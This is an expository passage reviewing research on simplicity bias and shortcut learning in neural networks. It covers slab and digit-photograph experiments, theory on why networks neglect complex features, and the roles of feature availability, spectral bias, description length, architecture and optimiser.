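The tests use randomised AUC as well as randomised accuracy. AUC here is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the logits rank positive examples above negative ones. With balanced classes, 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. AUC can reveal weak reliance that accuracy misses. In the (3y, y) example, shuffling the strong feature would cut accuracy to 50%, but AUC would stay at about 0.8 because the weak feature would still shift every logit slightly in the right direction. A fall in AUC to 0.5 is therefore stronger evidence of neglect than a fall in accuracy to 50%.

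| Features in the data | AUC, simplest feature shuffled | AUC, all others shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One linear, 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab, 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One linear, one 7-slab | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| One linear, 249 slabs | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| MNIST digit, CIFAR picture | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

The first two rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks with one or two layers. The networks ignored 5-slabs when a linear feature was available, but relied entirely on a 5-slab when the alternatives were 7-slabs. So these networks can learn a 5-slab. Shah and colleagues confirmed this by removing the simplest feature from the data. Networks trained on the same number of examples then learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

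A network can make some use of the shuffled features and still have a perfect AUC, as one with the logit 2a + b would in the cow example, so the researchers also compared the logits. For networks with 100 hidden units, shuffling every complex feature left the distribution of logits over the positive examples essentially unchanged.

The researchers reached the same conclusion by searching for a single small change that would overturn the networks' predictions when added to any input. In the data with one linear feature and many 5-slabs, 99.6% of that change fell on the linear feature. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were also vulnerable to essentially the same change, as one would expect if they had all learned the same rule.

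### Digits joined to photographs

The last row of the table comes from an experiment on images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class paired a zero with a car, and images in the other paired a one with a truck. After training on 50,000 of these images, four standard convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) classified the test images almost perfectly. Randomising the digits in the test images reduced the networks' AUC to about chance, while randomising the photographs did not change it. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result.

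GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the cars from the trucks using the photographs alone. The digits allow higher accuracy, so they are slightly more useful on new images. That difference might explain a preference for the digits, but it hardly explains a complete disregard of the photographs.

The neglect could also depend on when training stopped, which was after 500 passes through the data, or earlier if the loss fell below 0.01. A network that reads the digits reaches that loss quickly. Later work gives little reason to think that longer training would have made the networks use the photographs more. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* tracked networks as they trained on similar collages, and found that even those that had made some use of the photographs came to rely mainly on the digits if training went on long enough.

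### When the bias lowers ordinary accuracy

In all of these datasets the simple feature predicts the label perfectly, so a network can ignore the other features without losing accuracy on test data of the same kind. To test a case where relying on the simple feature limits accuracy, Shah and colleagues combined a noisy linear feature, which can give at most 95% accuracy, with 49 perfect 7-slabs. They trained fully connected networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples and tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each size.

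The best networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% test accuracy. Shuffling the noisy linear feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. When the researchers removed that feature, networks of the same sizes learned the slabs and reached about 100%. The settings that worked for the slabs alone were among the 180 combinations that failed with the noisy feature present.

This result is harder to explain than the earlier ones. Gradient starvation and the theories of learning in stages predict lasting neglect when the simple feature removes the error. Here the simple feature leaves error on the examples between −0.1 and 0.1, about 4,000 of the 40,000, and the slabs could remove that error. Memorisation is part of the explanation. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above 95%, so the networks had fitted most of the ambiguous examples in ways that did not generalise to new data. Puli and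 colleagues' linear model memorised its exceptions in the same way.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. With stronger weight decay, the networks no longer memorised the ambiguous examples, and both training and test accuracy stayed at 95% even after 10 million updates. The networks did not learn the slabs even though there was still training error to learn from.

A shortage of useful examples may also have contributed. When the slabs are the only features, all 40,000 examples provide an error signal for learning them. But once a network has learned the noisy linear feature, only about 4,000 examples still have a substantial error. The control therefore shows that 40,000 examples are enough to learn the slabs, but not that 4,000 are. The theory of Marty and colleagues implies that the networks would learn the slabs given enough extra data. Repeating the experiment with ten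 times as many examples would help show whether more data can fix the failure.

### A theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that neglect occurs in a simplified version of the slab data, where each example has d input numbers. The first, the linear feature, equals the label. The second, a 3-slab reduced to three points, is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 with equal chance for positive ones. The other d − 2 numbers are random noise.

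The theorem says that after a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, and every hidden unit's weight on the linear feature has a size close to 2/√k, where k is the number of hidden units. The weight on the slab is at most of order 1/(√(dk) · log d), which is roughly √d times smaller and not much different from its random starting value. The result holds with high probability under these conditions:

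- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its output weights are fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and only the input weights change.
- The input weights start from very small random values.
- The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin.
- Each step uses a fresh batch of examples, and training makes a single pass through the data.
- The number of examples is at least of order d² and at most a fixed power of d, and d itself exceeds a multiple of √k · log k.

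The slab's weight barely changes because the updates from different examples mostly cancel. A hidden unit learns only from examples that activate it. Negative examples have a slab value of 0, so they don't change the slab's weight. Positive examples with a slab value of +1 move the weight in one direction, and those with a value of −1 move it in the other. If the unit is active equally often on both, these changes cancel exactly. The only imbalance comes from the slab weight itself, which makes the unit slightly more likely to be active for one of the two values.

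Let w₁ be the unit's weight on the linear feature, w₂ its weight on the slab, and n the length of its vector of noise weights. With p = w₁/n and q = w₂/n, the average updates are proportional to

- 2 + Φ(p + q) + Φ(p − q) − 2Φ(p) for the linear weight, and
- Φ(p + q) − Φ(p − q) for the slab weight,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The first expression is always close to 2, while the second nearly vanishes when q is small. With about 100 inputs, a typical starting value of q is 0.1. The linear weight's update is then about 25 times as large as the slab weight's when p is 0, 184 times when p is 2, and about 2,200 times when p is 3.

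The ratio increases because a unit with a large linear weight is active on nearly all positive examples, or on nearly none, and so hardly distinguishes the two sides of the slab. This differs from gradient starvation because the linear feature suppresses the slab while the error signal is still at full strength. Under the hinge loss, an example provides a full-strength error signal until its margin reaches 1, and the proof covers only the steps before any example reaches that margin.

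Under the hinge loss, all the gradients are zero once every margin exceeds 1, so later training can't make the network start using the slab. The logistic loss never becomes completely flat, so Puli and colleagues' objection to the theorem still applies to it.

The theorem also covers only very large d, because one step of the proof requires d to be at least exp((8c/η)²), where η is the step size and c is greater than 14. For a step size of 1, this number has more than 5,000 digits. Proofs of this kind often use far looser constants than the effect needs, but the theorem can't quantitatively predict the results of the 50-dimensional experiments. It does offer a plausible explanation for those results, because the 5-slabs and 7-slabs are also symmetrical, so the same cancellation should make the network slower to learn them at the start.

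### Remedies that failed

Shah and colleagues found that the obvious adjustments to training did not reduce the neglect. On data with one linear feature and many 7-slabs, AUC stayed at about 0.50 with the linear feature shuffled and 1.00 with the slabs shuffled. This held with dropout at rates up to 10% (the highest they tried), weight decay at two strengths a hundredfold apart, Adam or RMSProp in place of SGD, and random starting weights multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10. Smaller starting weights made the neglect more severe in the worked example, but here it was already complete at every scale. Averaging several networks trained on data with a noisy simple feature did not help either.

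Adversarial training seemed more promising. At each step, it changes every training input, within a fixed size limit, to increase the loss as much as possible, and trains the network on the results. If withstanding large changes requires complex features, this training directly rewards learning them. The experiment created this situation by combining ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps between the classes and ten 7-slabs with gaps three times as wide. A classifier using only the 5-slabs could withstand changes of at most 0.30, while one using every feature could withstand changes of up to about 0.62.

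Networks with 1,000 units per layer reached 100% accuracy against changes of up to 0.25 by combining several 5-slabs, without using the 7-slabs. When changes of 0.30 or more were allowed, the 7-slabs became necessary, but training failed and accuracy fell to 50%, which the paper attributes to difficulties with optimisation. Adversarial training therefore made the networks rely on more of the simple features, but not on the complex ones. Since no run succeeded against the larger changes, the experiment can't show what a successful one would have learned.

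On the digit and photograph images, adversarial training raised accuracy against altered pixels from about zero to at least 98%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. As evidence, they cite an accuracy of about 50%, labeled as the result of shuffling the photographs. That label would mean the networks depended on the photographs. They almost certainly meant shuffling the digits, because ordinary networks have the same accuracy in that column, and the paper's other results show that ordinary networks ignore the photographs.

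Pretraining on the complex feature partly prevented neglect. The researchers first trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then swapped an unused slab for a linear feature and continued training. The network still relied partly on the slabs but began to use the linear feature too, even though its initial rule was already accurate. When the researchers mixed the pretrained weights with at least an equal share of random ones, the network ended up using only the linear feature. These networks can therefore avoid complete neglect, but they had to start with the complex feature already learned.

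### How far the results carry over

The image result also held in a small vision transformer, a newer type of network than those in the original experiments. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the test in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*. The network classified 99.85% of ordinary test images correctly, 48.05% when the digits were shuffled and 99.85% when the photographs were shuffled. When they added a penalty that favours functions which vary smoothly between data points, and which had improved accuracy on other tasks, the figures were 99.90%, 47.95% and 99.90%. A penalty that rewards simplicity was unlikely to correct a preference for the simple feature, and they present the experiment as a failure case.

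*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* used a harder version with ten classes instead of two. A standard fully connected network scored 10%, no better than chance, on test images where only the photographs were informative. Networks with learned activation functions did better, but the researchers had selected those functions using validation images in which the photographs alone predicted the label. These networks were still less accurate on the photographs than a network trained on images where only the photographs were informative. The neglect is therefore not inevitable, but reducing it here required information that the training set did not contain. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that repeated rounds of a modified training procedure also increased the information about the photographs in networks' middle layers.

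*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the original theoretical analysis to data that a single straight boundary can't separate. It predicts that when simple features are enough to fit the training set, a network effectively loses all other features, including the random ones it started with. Its tests on digits and photographs are consistent with this.

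These replications confirm what happens on this kind of data, but they mostly reuse the same construction. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) describes the joined images as an established benchmark for simplicity bias and uses them to evaluate networks that learn without labels. Repeating the experiment on joined images gives little evidence about photographs in which the competing features are parts of one scene.

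Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use constructed datasets because they lack a general definition of a feature. In the slab datasets, each feature is one number, and features can be ranked exactly by counting linear pieces. Nobody has counted the pieces needed for a handwritten digit or a truck. The claim that digits are simpler rests on intuition and on how easily networks learn them, so the image experiments can't show that the number of pieces decides the outcome.

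The constructed datasets also make neglect unusually easy. The simple feature is present in every example, separates the classes cleanly and is much easier to learn than the other features. In ordinary photographs, features vary in strength and are often partly hidden, so a network that used only one would make mistakes, and training would push it to learn others. The partial reliance on backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues measured on ImageNet fits this account better than the all-or-nothing pattern in the table does.

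Evidence from more realistic tasks suggests that the bias varies in strength and is not always harmful. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, did better on wildlife photographs from camera traps when the researchers strengthened the bias. A vision transformer that started with a stronger bias did better on the same photographs when they weakened it.

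## What decides which feature wins?

The slab experiments ranked features by the number of linear pieces in their boundaries, while the worked example with inputs (3y, y) ranked them by size. Both rankings predicted which feature won. Papers in this field use "simple" and "salient" for at least six different properties, listed below.

| Property | Which feature counts as easier |
| --- | --- |
| Shape of the boundary | The one that needs fewer linear pieces |
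| Signal strength | The one that changes the input more, through size, contrast or repetition |
| Spatial frequency | The one made of coarse patterns, such as an area of plain colour |
| Frequency among examples | The one present in more training examples |
| Predictiveness | The one that agrees with the label more often |
| Description length | The one whose rule takes fewer bits to write down |

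All six agree on the grass behind the cows, but they conflict on a small white patch in the corner of an image. The patch is a fine detail and covers few pixels, so it ranks low on spatial frequency and on size. But it always sits in the same place, so a single threshold on a few pixel values detects it. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) used digit images in which such a patch appeared in 95% of one class and 5% of the other. They found that the parts of the network's output that training fits fastest concentrated on the patch.

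### Features that predict equally well

A network can prefer one feature over another even when both predict the label equally well, so predictiveness alone doesn't decide which feature wins. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images of objects with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Two of these features each determined the label. They then tested how well a linear decoder could recover each feature from the networks' upper layers. Colour was easier to decode than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier than texture when those two did. Some AlexNet layers carried less information about the losing feature than they had before training, even though that feature predicted every label.

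The same order (colour, then shape, then texture) already held in networks with random weights. Decodability before training therefore roughly predicts which feature the network will favour. It also measures availability without reference to which feature wins, so the definition isn't circular.

A decoder finds what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested use directly. The training images showed small symbols on a black background, and each symbol's colour, scale, shape and orientation all indicated the same one of three classes. The test images mixed the cues, so that a symbol might have the colour of class 1 and the shape of class 2, and the network's answer showed which cue it followed. The answers of a fully connected network and a vision transformer matched colour almost 100% of the time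 and matched the other cues only at the chance rate of 33%. A 20-layer ResNet also preferred colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking barely changed over ten random starts, and scale became the preferred cue when the researchers removed colour as a cue.

To explain the order of preference, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's description length by looking for the smallest ResNet that could learn the cue's labels with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation. This ranking matches the order of preference. However, it covers only four cues, and the parameter count depends on the type of network, because convolutional filters suit some cues better than others. Another of their measures gave a slightly different order. When they disturbed the weights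 of networks that already relied on one cue and retrained them, reliance on shape was more stable than reliance on scale, although networks trained from scratch preferred scale.

When ethnicity, gender and age all matched the label in photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so they probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

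Whether texture or shape is more available to a network depends on how the particular textures and shapes appear in the data. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape, whereas shape won in Hermann and Lampinen's images. The first finding comes from a classification test and the second from a decoding test, but the images also differ.

### Spectral bias

Kernel theory combines several of these properties into one number. In the very wide networks of the neural tangent kernel regime, a fixed matrix describes how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. This matrix has a set of independent directions, each a pattern of outputs across the training set, and each direction has an eigenvalue λ. Lim and colleagues set out the standard result for squared error. After training for time t with learning rate η, the fraction of the error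 left in a direction is

exp(−ηλt).

Spectral bias is the resulting tendency to learn directions with large eigenvalues first. If two directions have eigenvalues 3 and 1, 22% of the second direction's error remains when the first has 1% left.

Many papers use "spectral bias" more narrowly for the tendency of networks to learn rules that vary slowly with the input before rules that vary quickly. This frequency is a property of the rule, not of the image. Overall brightness has the lowest spatial frequency of any image property, but a rule that switched class six times as brightness rose, as in a 7-slab, would have a high frequency. Spectral bias in this sense agrees with the ranking by linear pieces, while spatial frequency can give the opposite ranking.

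Eigenvalues also depend on how common a feature is. Lim and colleagues analyse a linear network on data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land. If a cluster holds a share π of the examples, its centre lies at distance d from the origin, the centres are at right angles to each other, and v is the average variance within clusters, then the cluster's direction has eigenvalue

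λ = v + πd².

The network therefore learns both common clusters and distant clusters quickly, and one property can compensate for the other. Doubling a cluster's distance increases πd² as much as making it four times as common.

However, a feature that is learned quickly does not necessarily have a lasting influence. In the same analysis, a fully trained linear network's output at the centre of a cluster has size πd²/(v + πd²), compared with a correct value of size 1. The table shows both formulas evaluated with invented numbers for one cluster with 95% of the examples and another with 5%, both at distance 1.

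| Variance within clusters | Ratio of learning speeds | Final output, common cluster | Final output, rare cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 7 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 19 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When the clusters are tight, the network learns the rare one much later but eventually fits it almost perfectly. When the clusters are scattered, the learning speeds differ less, but the network still fits the rare cluster poorly after training has converged. A ranking by learning speed alone would not show this difference in final fit.

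Lim and colleagues also find that the preference for common features can persist under methods that control the margin, including spectral decoupling. They conclude that the max-margin bias described by Puli and colleagues can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. Their proofs cover linear networks with squared error, and their experiments support extending the results to a small ReLU network and a ResNet-18. In the real image datasets they measured, the shortcut predicted the labels less well than the intended feature but aligned better with the directions with large eigenvalues.

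### Availability against predictiveness

Hermann and Lampinen found that a more available, or easier, feature could suppress a harder one that predicted the label better. Their inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first half contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the second half contained a hard one that required an exclusive-or rule, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in every test, while the easy feature's agreement ranged from 50% to 100%. The training sets had only 256 examples, which may have made the exclusive-or rule harder to learn.

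Hermann and colleagues varied availability and predictiveness independently. For each example, they generated two hidden numbers: a core feature whose sign matched the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut whose sign matched it at most 90% of the time. They embedded both numbers in a 100-dimensional input and multiplied the shortcut's contribution by an adjustable factor. Changing this factor made the shortcut stronger or weaker in the input without changing how well it predicted the label.

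Some use of the shortcut is sensible here, since it carries information. The researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They scored reliance from −1, for predictions that follow only the core feature, to +1, for predictions that follow only the shortcut, and defined shortcut bias as the network's score minus the optimal classifier's. When the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. (This ratio follows from their settings, which include a correlation of 0.6 between the two features within each class.)

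When both features were right 90% of the time, fully connected networks with eight layers relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on this shortcut even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the other feature, the bias toward it grew as the researchers added layers. A feature passed through fewer random nonlinear layers also had an advantage over one passed through more.

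Linear models showed little of this bias in Hermann and colleagues' data, although the linear model in the (3y, y) example relied heavily on the larger feature. The results differ because their data is noisy, with each feature sometimes wrong when the other is right, so squared error has a single best solution. Making a feature 64 times larger makes its best weight 64 times smaller, so a fully trained linear model makes the same predictions. In the (3y, y) data, many combinations of weights fit perfectly, so the weights the model learns depend on the path of training. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to bring the bias back in the noisy data.

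Their theory of two-layer ReLU networks gives a rule for the trade-off. Let μ be the average value of a hidden feature in the positive class, measured in standard deviations. A predictiveness of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85% to μ = 1.04. If A is how many times more strongly the shortcut appears in the input, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

A · μ(shortcut) > μ(core).

An 85% shortcut would need to be only 1.24 times as strong as a 90% core feature, while a 60% shortcut would need to be about five times as strong. The theorem establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. It applies to very wide networks, assumes nearly noiseless features, and relies on an approximate formula for the kernel. Even under these conditions, the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of the quantity studied.

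The effect also occurs in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, and used their colours as the two features. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour than the square's, even in some cases where the circle's colour was less predictive. They then trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the backgrounds became more predictive, accuracy on birds over the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Whether a celebrity was smiling had a similar effect on networks trained to predict the label "attractive".

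The networks relied more on the bird when the Waterbirds images had a larger bird, a grey background, added noise, or a background with patches missing. Filtering out the background's fine detail also helped. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, however, the coarse components served as the shortcut, so spatial frequency alone doesn't determine which feature wins. The Waterbirds edits also separate availability from predictiveness less cleanly than the amplification experiment does, because a heavily blurred or masked background no longer shows clearly whether it is land or water. Some of the improvement could come from making the background less predictive rather than less available.

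### Strength and correlation at the start of training

A simple inequality describes how a strong but unreliable feature can take the lead. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, consider a core feature of strength c that always matches the label, and a spurious feature of strength s that matches it in a fraction a of examples. All examples have the same expected error at the start. The examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label push the network towards using it, and the rest push equally hard the other way, so the net push is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. The network therefore learns the spurious feature faster at first if

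s(2a − 1) > c.

When s = 2 and c = 1, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time makes the left side 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the spurious feature leads. At 70% agreement, the left side is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the core feature leads. At 75%, the two features are tied.

The inequality also determines what happens to the exceptions, such as waterbirds over land. Their margin initially changes at a rate of ½(c − s(2a − 1)), which is −0.4 in the 95% case and +0.1 in the 70% case. With 95% agreement, the first steps of training therefore make the network worse on the exceptions.

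A feature's "strength" is its contribution to the kernel, which in a linear model is the square of its size. The features in the (3y, y) example have strengths 9 and 1, so they supplied the margin in a ratio of nine to one. A spurious feature twice as large as the core feature has s = 4 and takes the lead at any agreement above 62.5%. Fazla and Hashemi checked their condition on a linear model and report a change in behaviour at the predicted boundary, but they used the features' sizes as strengths without squaring them, so the check supports the general trade-off better than the exact threshold.

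The condition determines which feature leads at the start, but the lead can change. As the network fits the majority of examples, their error shrinks while the exceptions' error remains. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of examples, the push towards it reverses once the error on an exception exceeds 19 times the error on a typical example. In a linear model with inputs (y, 2y) for most examples and (y, −2y) for the exceptions, the max-margin solution puts no weight on the spurious feature, however rare the exceptions are. A real network can memorise the exceptions, as Puli and colleagues' model did, and the feature that led early may then keep its lead. Fazla and Hashemi observed the early lead in a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where the logits produced by the backgrounds alone settled much sooner than those produced by the birds alone.

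### Description length and the amount of data

The conditions so far don't mention the number of training examples. Marty and colleagues put it at the centre of their account, which treats learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images they already have. You could send a model that predicts the labels, followed by corrections wherever it predicts badly. The total cost is

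bits to describe the model + N × excess bits per label.

Sending a label takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gives that label. The excess is the average number of bits above what the best possible predictor would need. The account predicts that a network will use whichever feature gives the lowest total.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.8 bits per label. A reliable feature takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label. A complex feature that holds only in the training data takes 10,000 bits and wastes none.

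| Training examples | Shortcut | Reliable feature | Complex feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 500 bits | 1,150 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 5,000 | 4,100 bits | 2,500 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 50,000 | 40,100 bits | 16,000 bits | 10,000 bits |

The shortcut gives the shortest total description up to 1,800 examples, since (1,000 − 100) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 1,800. The reliable feature then gives the shortest description up to 30,000 examples, and the complex feature does beyond that. The description of the model itself has a fixed length, but the description of its mistakes grows with each new example. More data therefore first favors the reliable feature over a simple shortcut that predicts poorly, and later favors a complex feature that predicts the training labels better than the reliable one does. If that complex feature fails outside the training data, the extra examples have made the model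 less reliable.

Marty and colleagues tested both transitions by training networks to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the first test, the digit's shape always determined the label, and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Colour alone therefore leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. Networks relied on colour when trained on small samples and on shape when trained on larger ones.

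The second test flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit could predict at most 85% of them. Colour now matched the final label exactly, but through two opposite codes. In half the images, green meant the label for low digits and red the label for high digits. In the other half the meanings were swapped, so colour alone was useless. A watermark, a column of black and white pixels at the edge of each image, showed which code applied. Each code had 50 watermarks of its own. A network that memorised all 100 could combine them with the colours to predict every label, including the flipped ones. Networks relied most on the digit at intermediate sample sizes, then shifted to the watermarks as the samples grew. A network that relied on memorised watermarks would have no way to determine which code applied to an image with a new one.

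The researchers repeated the tests with different settings. Networks abandoned colour after fewer examples when it was less reliable, and took longer to adopt watermarks when there were more of them to memorise. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt change.

This agreement is impressive, but the measure of complexity depends on the network. To estimate how many bits a feature needs, Marty and colleagues trained the same kind of network on growing samples in which only that feature was informative, and added up its excess loss on new examples until it had learned the feature. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The theory does predict the result of competition between features from their separate learning curves,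 but it doesn't explain why one curve is steeper than another. The training loss doesn't penalize description length, so the preference must come from the network and the way it learns.

The experiments used a small fully connected network and cleanly separable features. In real images, several partly predictive features may combine, and a network may never rely mainly on one. The account still suggests why pretraining might help. A network that has already learned about shapes from other images needs fewer additional bits to use them, so it should switch to the reliable feature after seeing fewer examples. Consistent with this, Hermann and colleagues report that pretraining on ImageNet helped on Waterbirds, although the pretrained networks still responded to changes in the availability of the background.

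## Does the bias come from gradient descent or from the network itself?

In explanations based on gradient starvation and learning in stages, the bias comes from the path that gradient descent takes through the possible weights. In a rival explanation, the path matters little. If most weight settings of a common architecture already compute simple functions, then almost any search method that fits the training data will find a simple function.

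The example with inputs (3y, y) shows how a preference can exist without training. If we repeatedly draw both weights of the linear model from a standard normal distribution and keep only the pairs that give a margin of 4.6, the kept pairs average (1.38, 0.46), exactly the weights that gradient descent reaches at that margin. Random draws fairly often produce the w₁ of about 1.5 needed to reach this margin with the strong feature alone, but they almost never produce the w₂ of 4.6 needed to reach it with the weak feature alone. The weak feature supplies more than half the margin in fewer than 3% of the kept pairs.

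Both positions therefore predict the same average preference here. Telling them apart requires an experiment that removes the optimiser, or changes it while keeping the architecture fixed.

### Networks that nobody has trained

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks. They gave the networks random weights, fed them a regular grid of inputs between −1 and 1, and recorded the outputs. For a network with two input numbers, the outputs form a greyscale picture of the function it computes. They measured the picture's complexity by the average frequency of the waves that add up to it, the average order of the polynomials that add up to it, and how far a standard compression algorithm could shrink it. The three measures agreed closely.

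Fully connected ReLU networks with randomly drawn weights almost always computed smooth, slowly varying functions. This held at every depth and weight size tested, and the number of units per layer made no difference. ReLU networks can represent complicated functions, but only with finely adjusted weights, which random draws are unlikely to produce.

With tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions, complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, also raised complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept it low at any depth. So only some network designs have a bias toward simplicity. The bias also appeared in an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, which generated fairly simple, compressible sequences of tokens. Switching to tanh or sine activations made these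 sequences more complex.

According to the same paper, Mingard and colleagues (2019) and others had already found that untrained networks are biased towards functions that give most inputs the same answer, though only in networks with yes-or-no inputs or outputs. Because an untrained network has no labels to fit, these results describe the functions that a search draws from, but not which one it returns when several fit the data.

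### Fitting the data without gradients

According to Teney and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added the labels back and searched for networks without using gradients. One method was to draw random weights and keep the networks that fit the training data. The networks they found generalised to test data as often as networks trained by gradient descent.

Teney and colleagues tested this result against a control network that sets the strength of each wave frequency directly. This network has no preference for low frequencies, so its random functions look like white noise. The result held when they changed the loss function, but not when they switched to this network. The result therefore requires both a good fit to the training data and an architecture that makes simple fits much more common than complicated ones.

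This is the best evidence that the bias comes from the network itself, because the networks are found without gradient descent but must still fit the labels. However, it concerns accuracy on ordinary test data, and doesn't establish which of two redundant features, such as the digit or the photograph in a joined image, a network found by guessing would use.

### Why the preference helps

Suppose a task has ten yes-or-no inputs, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and the training data cover half of them. The other 512 labels could be anything, so 2⁵¹² functions fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random would be right about half the time on new cases. It can do better only by favouring functions that resemble the true rule. Favouring slowly varying functions works when similar inputs tend to share a label. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues,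 2025) studies cases where simplicity bias does harm, but it also cites a large body of work, including Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), that credits the bias with good generalisation on data like the training data. Gradient descent can train the network with no frequency preference, but Teney and colleagues found that network practically useless.

The same preference hurts generalization when the true rule is complicated. In one task, the input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by M. When M is small, the label changes more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network solved the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new lists. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers multiplied the input to every unit by a suitable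 constant. The harder versions needed a larger constant.

Increasing this constant also changed which feature a network relied on. The training images showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and both predicted a numerical label. Networks relied on the colour when the constant was small. They performed best on the digit at an intermediate value and worse at larger ones. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* later reported similar shifts with learned activation functions.

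These last experiments do not isolate the architecture, because gradient descent trained all the networks and changing the activation function also changes the gradients. Teney and colleagues tested the role of the training path more directly by starting gradient descent from weights that compute a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple functions. Training did not end at a complex solution. But the starting point matters in some set-ups. When Shah and colleagues pretrained a network on slabs, it kept using them after a linear feature became available. The starting point would have made no difference if the available weight settings alone determined the outcome.

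### Steepest by which measure?

The other way to distinguish between the positions is to keep the network and change the optimiser. The steepest way down, which people often say gradient descent takes, depends on how one measures the length of a step.

In the (3y, y) example, changing the weights by small amounts Δ₁ and Δ₂ raises the margin by 3Δ₁ + Δ₂. If the length of a step is its straight-line distance, √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²), the best step of length 1 is (0.95, 0.32), which raises the margin by 3.16. Gradient descent moves in this direction. If the length is instead the largest change to any single weight, the best step of length 1 is (1, 1), which raises the margin by 4. A step of length 1 in gradient descent's direction is then (1, 0.33), which raises the margin by only 3.33.

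Sign-based updates follow the second measure. They move every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Adam, the default optimiser for many networks, is a smoothed version of this. It divides the recent average of each weight's gradient by the square root of the recent average of the squared gradient. In this example the gradient for w₁ is always three times the gradient for w₂, and the division removes that factor, so Adam also moves both weights by the same amount.

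Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and measures the size of a step by the most it can stretch any input of length 1. To find the steepest step by this measure, it splits the gradient matrix into independent directions, as singular value decomposition does, and sets all their strengths to 1.

| Update rule | Weights at margin 4.6 | Confidence from the weak feature alone | Confidence in the right label when the strong feature misleads |
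| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | (1.38, 0.46) | 61% | 2.5% |
| Sign-based | (1.15, 1.15) | 76% | 9% |
| Muon | (1.38, 0.46) | 61% | 2.5% |

Sign-based updates cut the strong feature's advantage in the margin from 9:1 to 3:1. The remaining advantage comes from the size of the input. Sign-based updates also stop the compound growth that depth produces. If each weight is a product of two factors that start at 0.01, gradient descent makes the strong weight 617 times the weak one, while sign-based updates keep the two equal.

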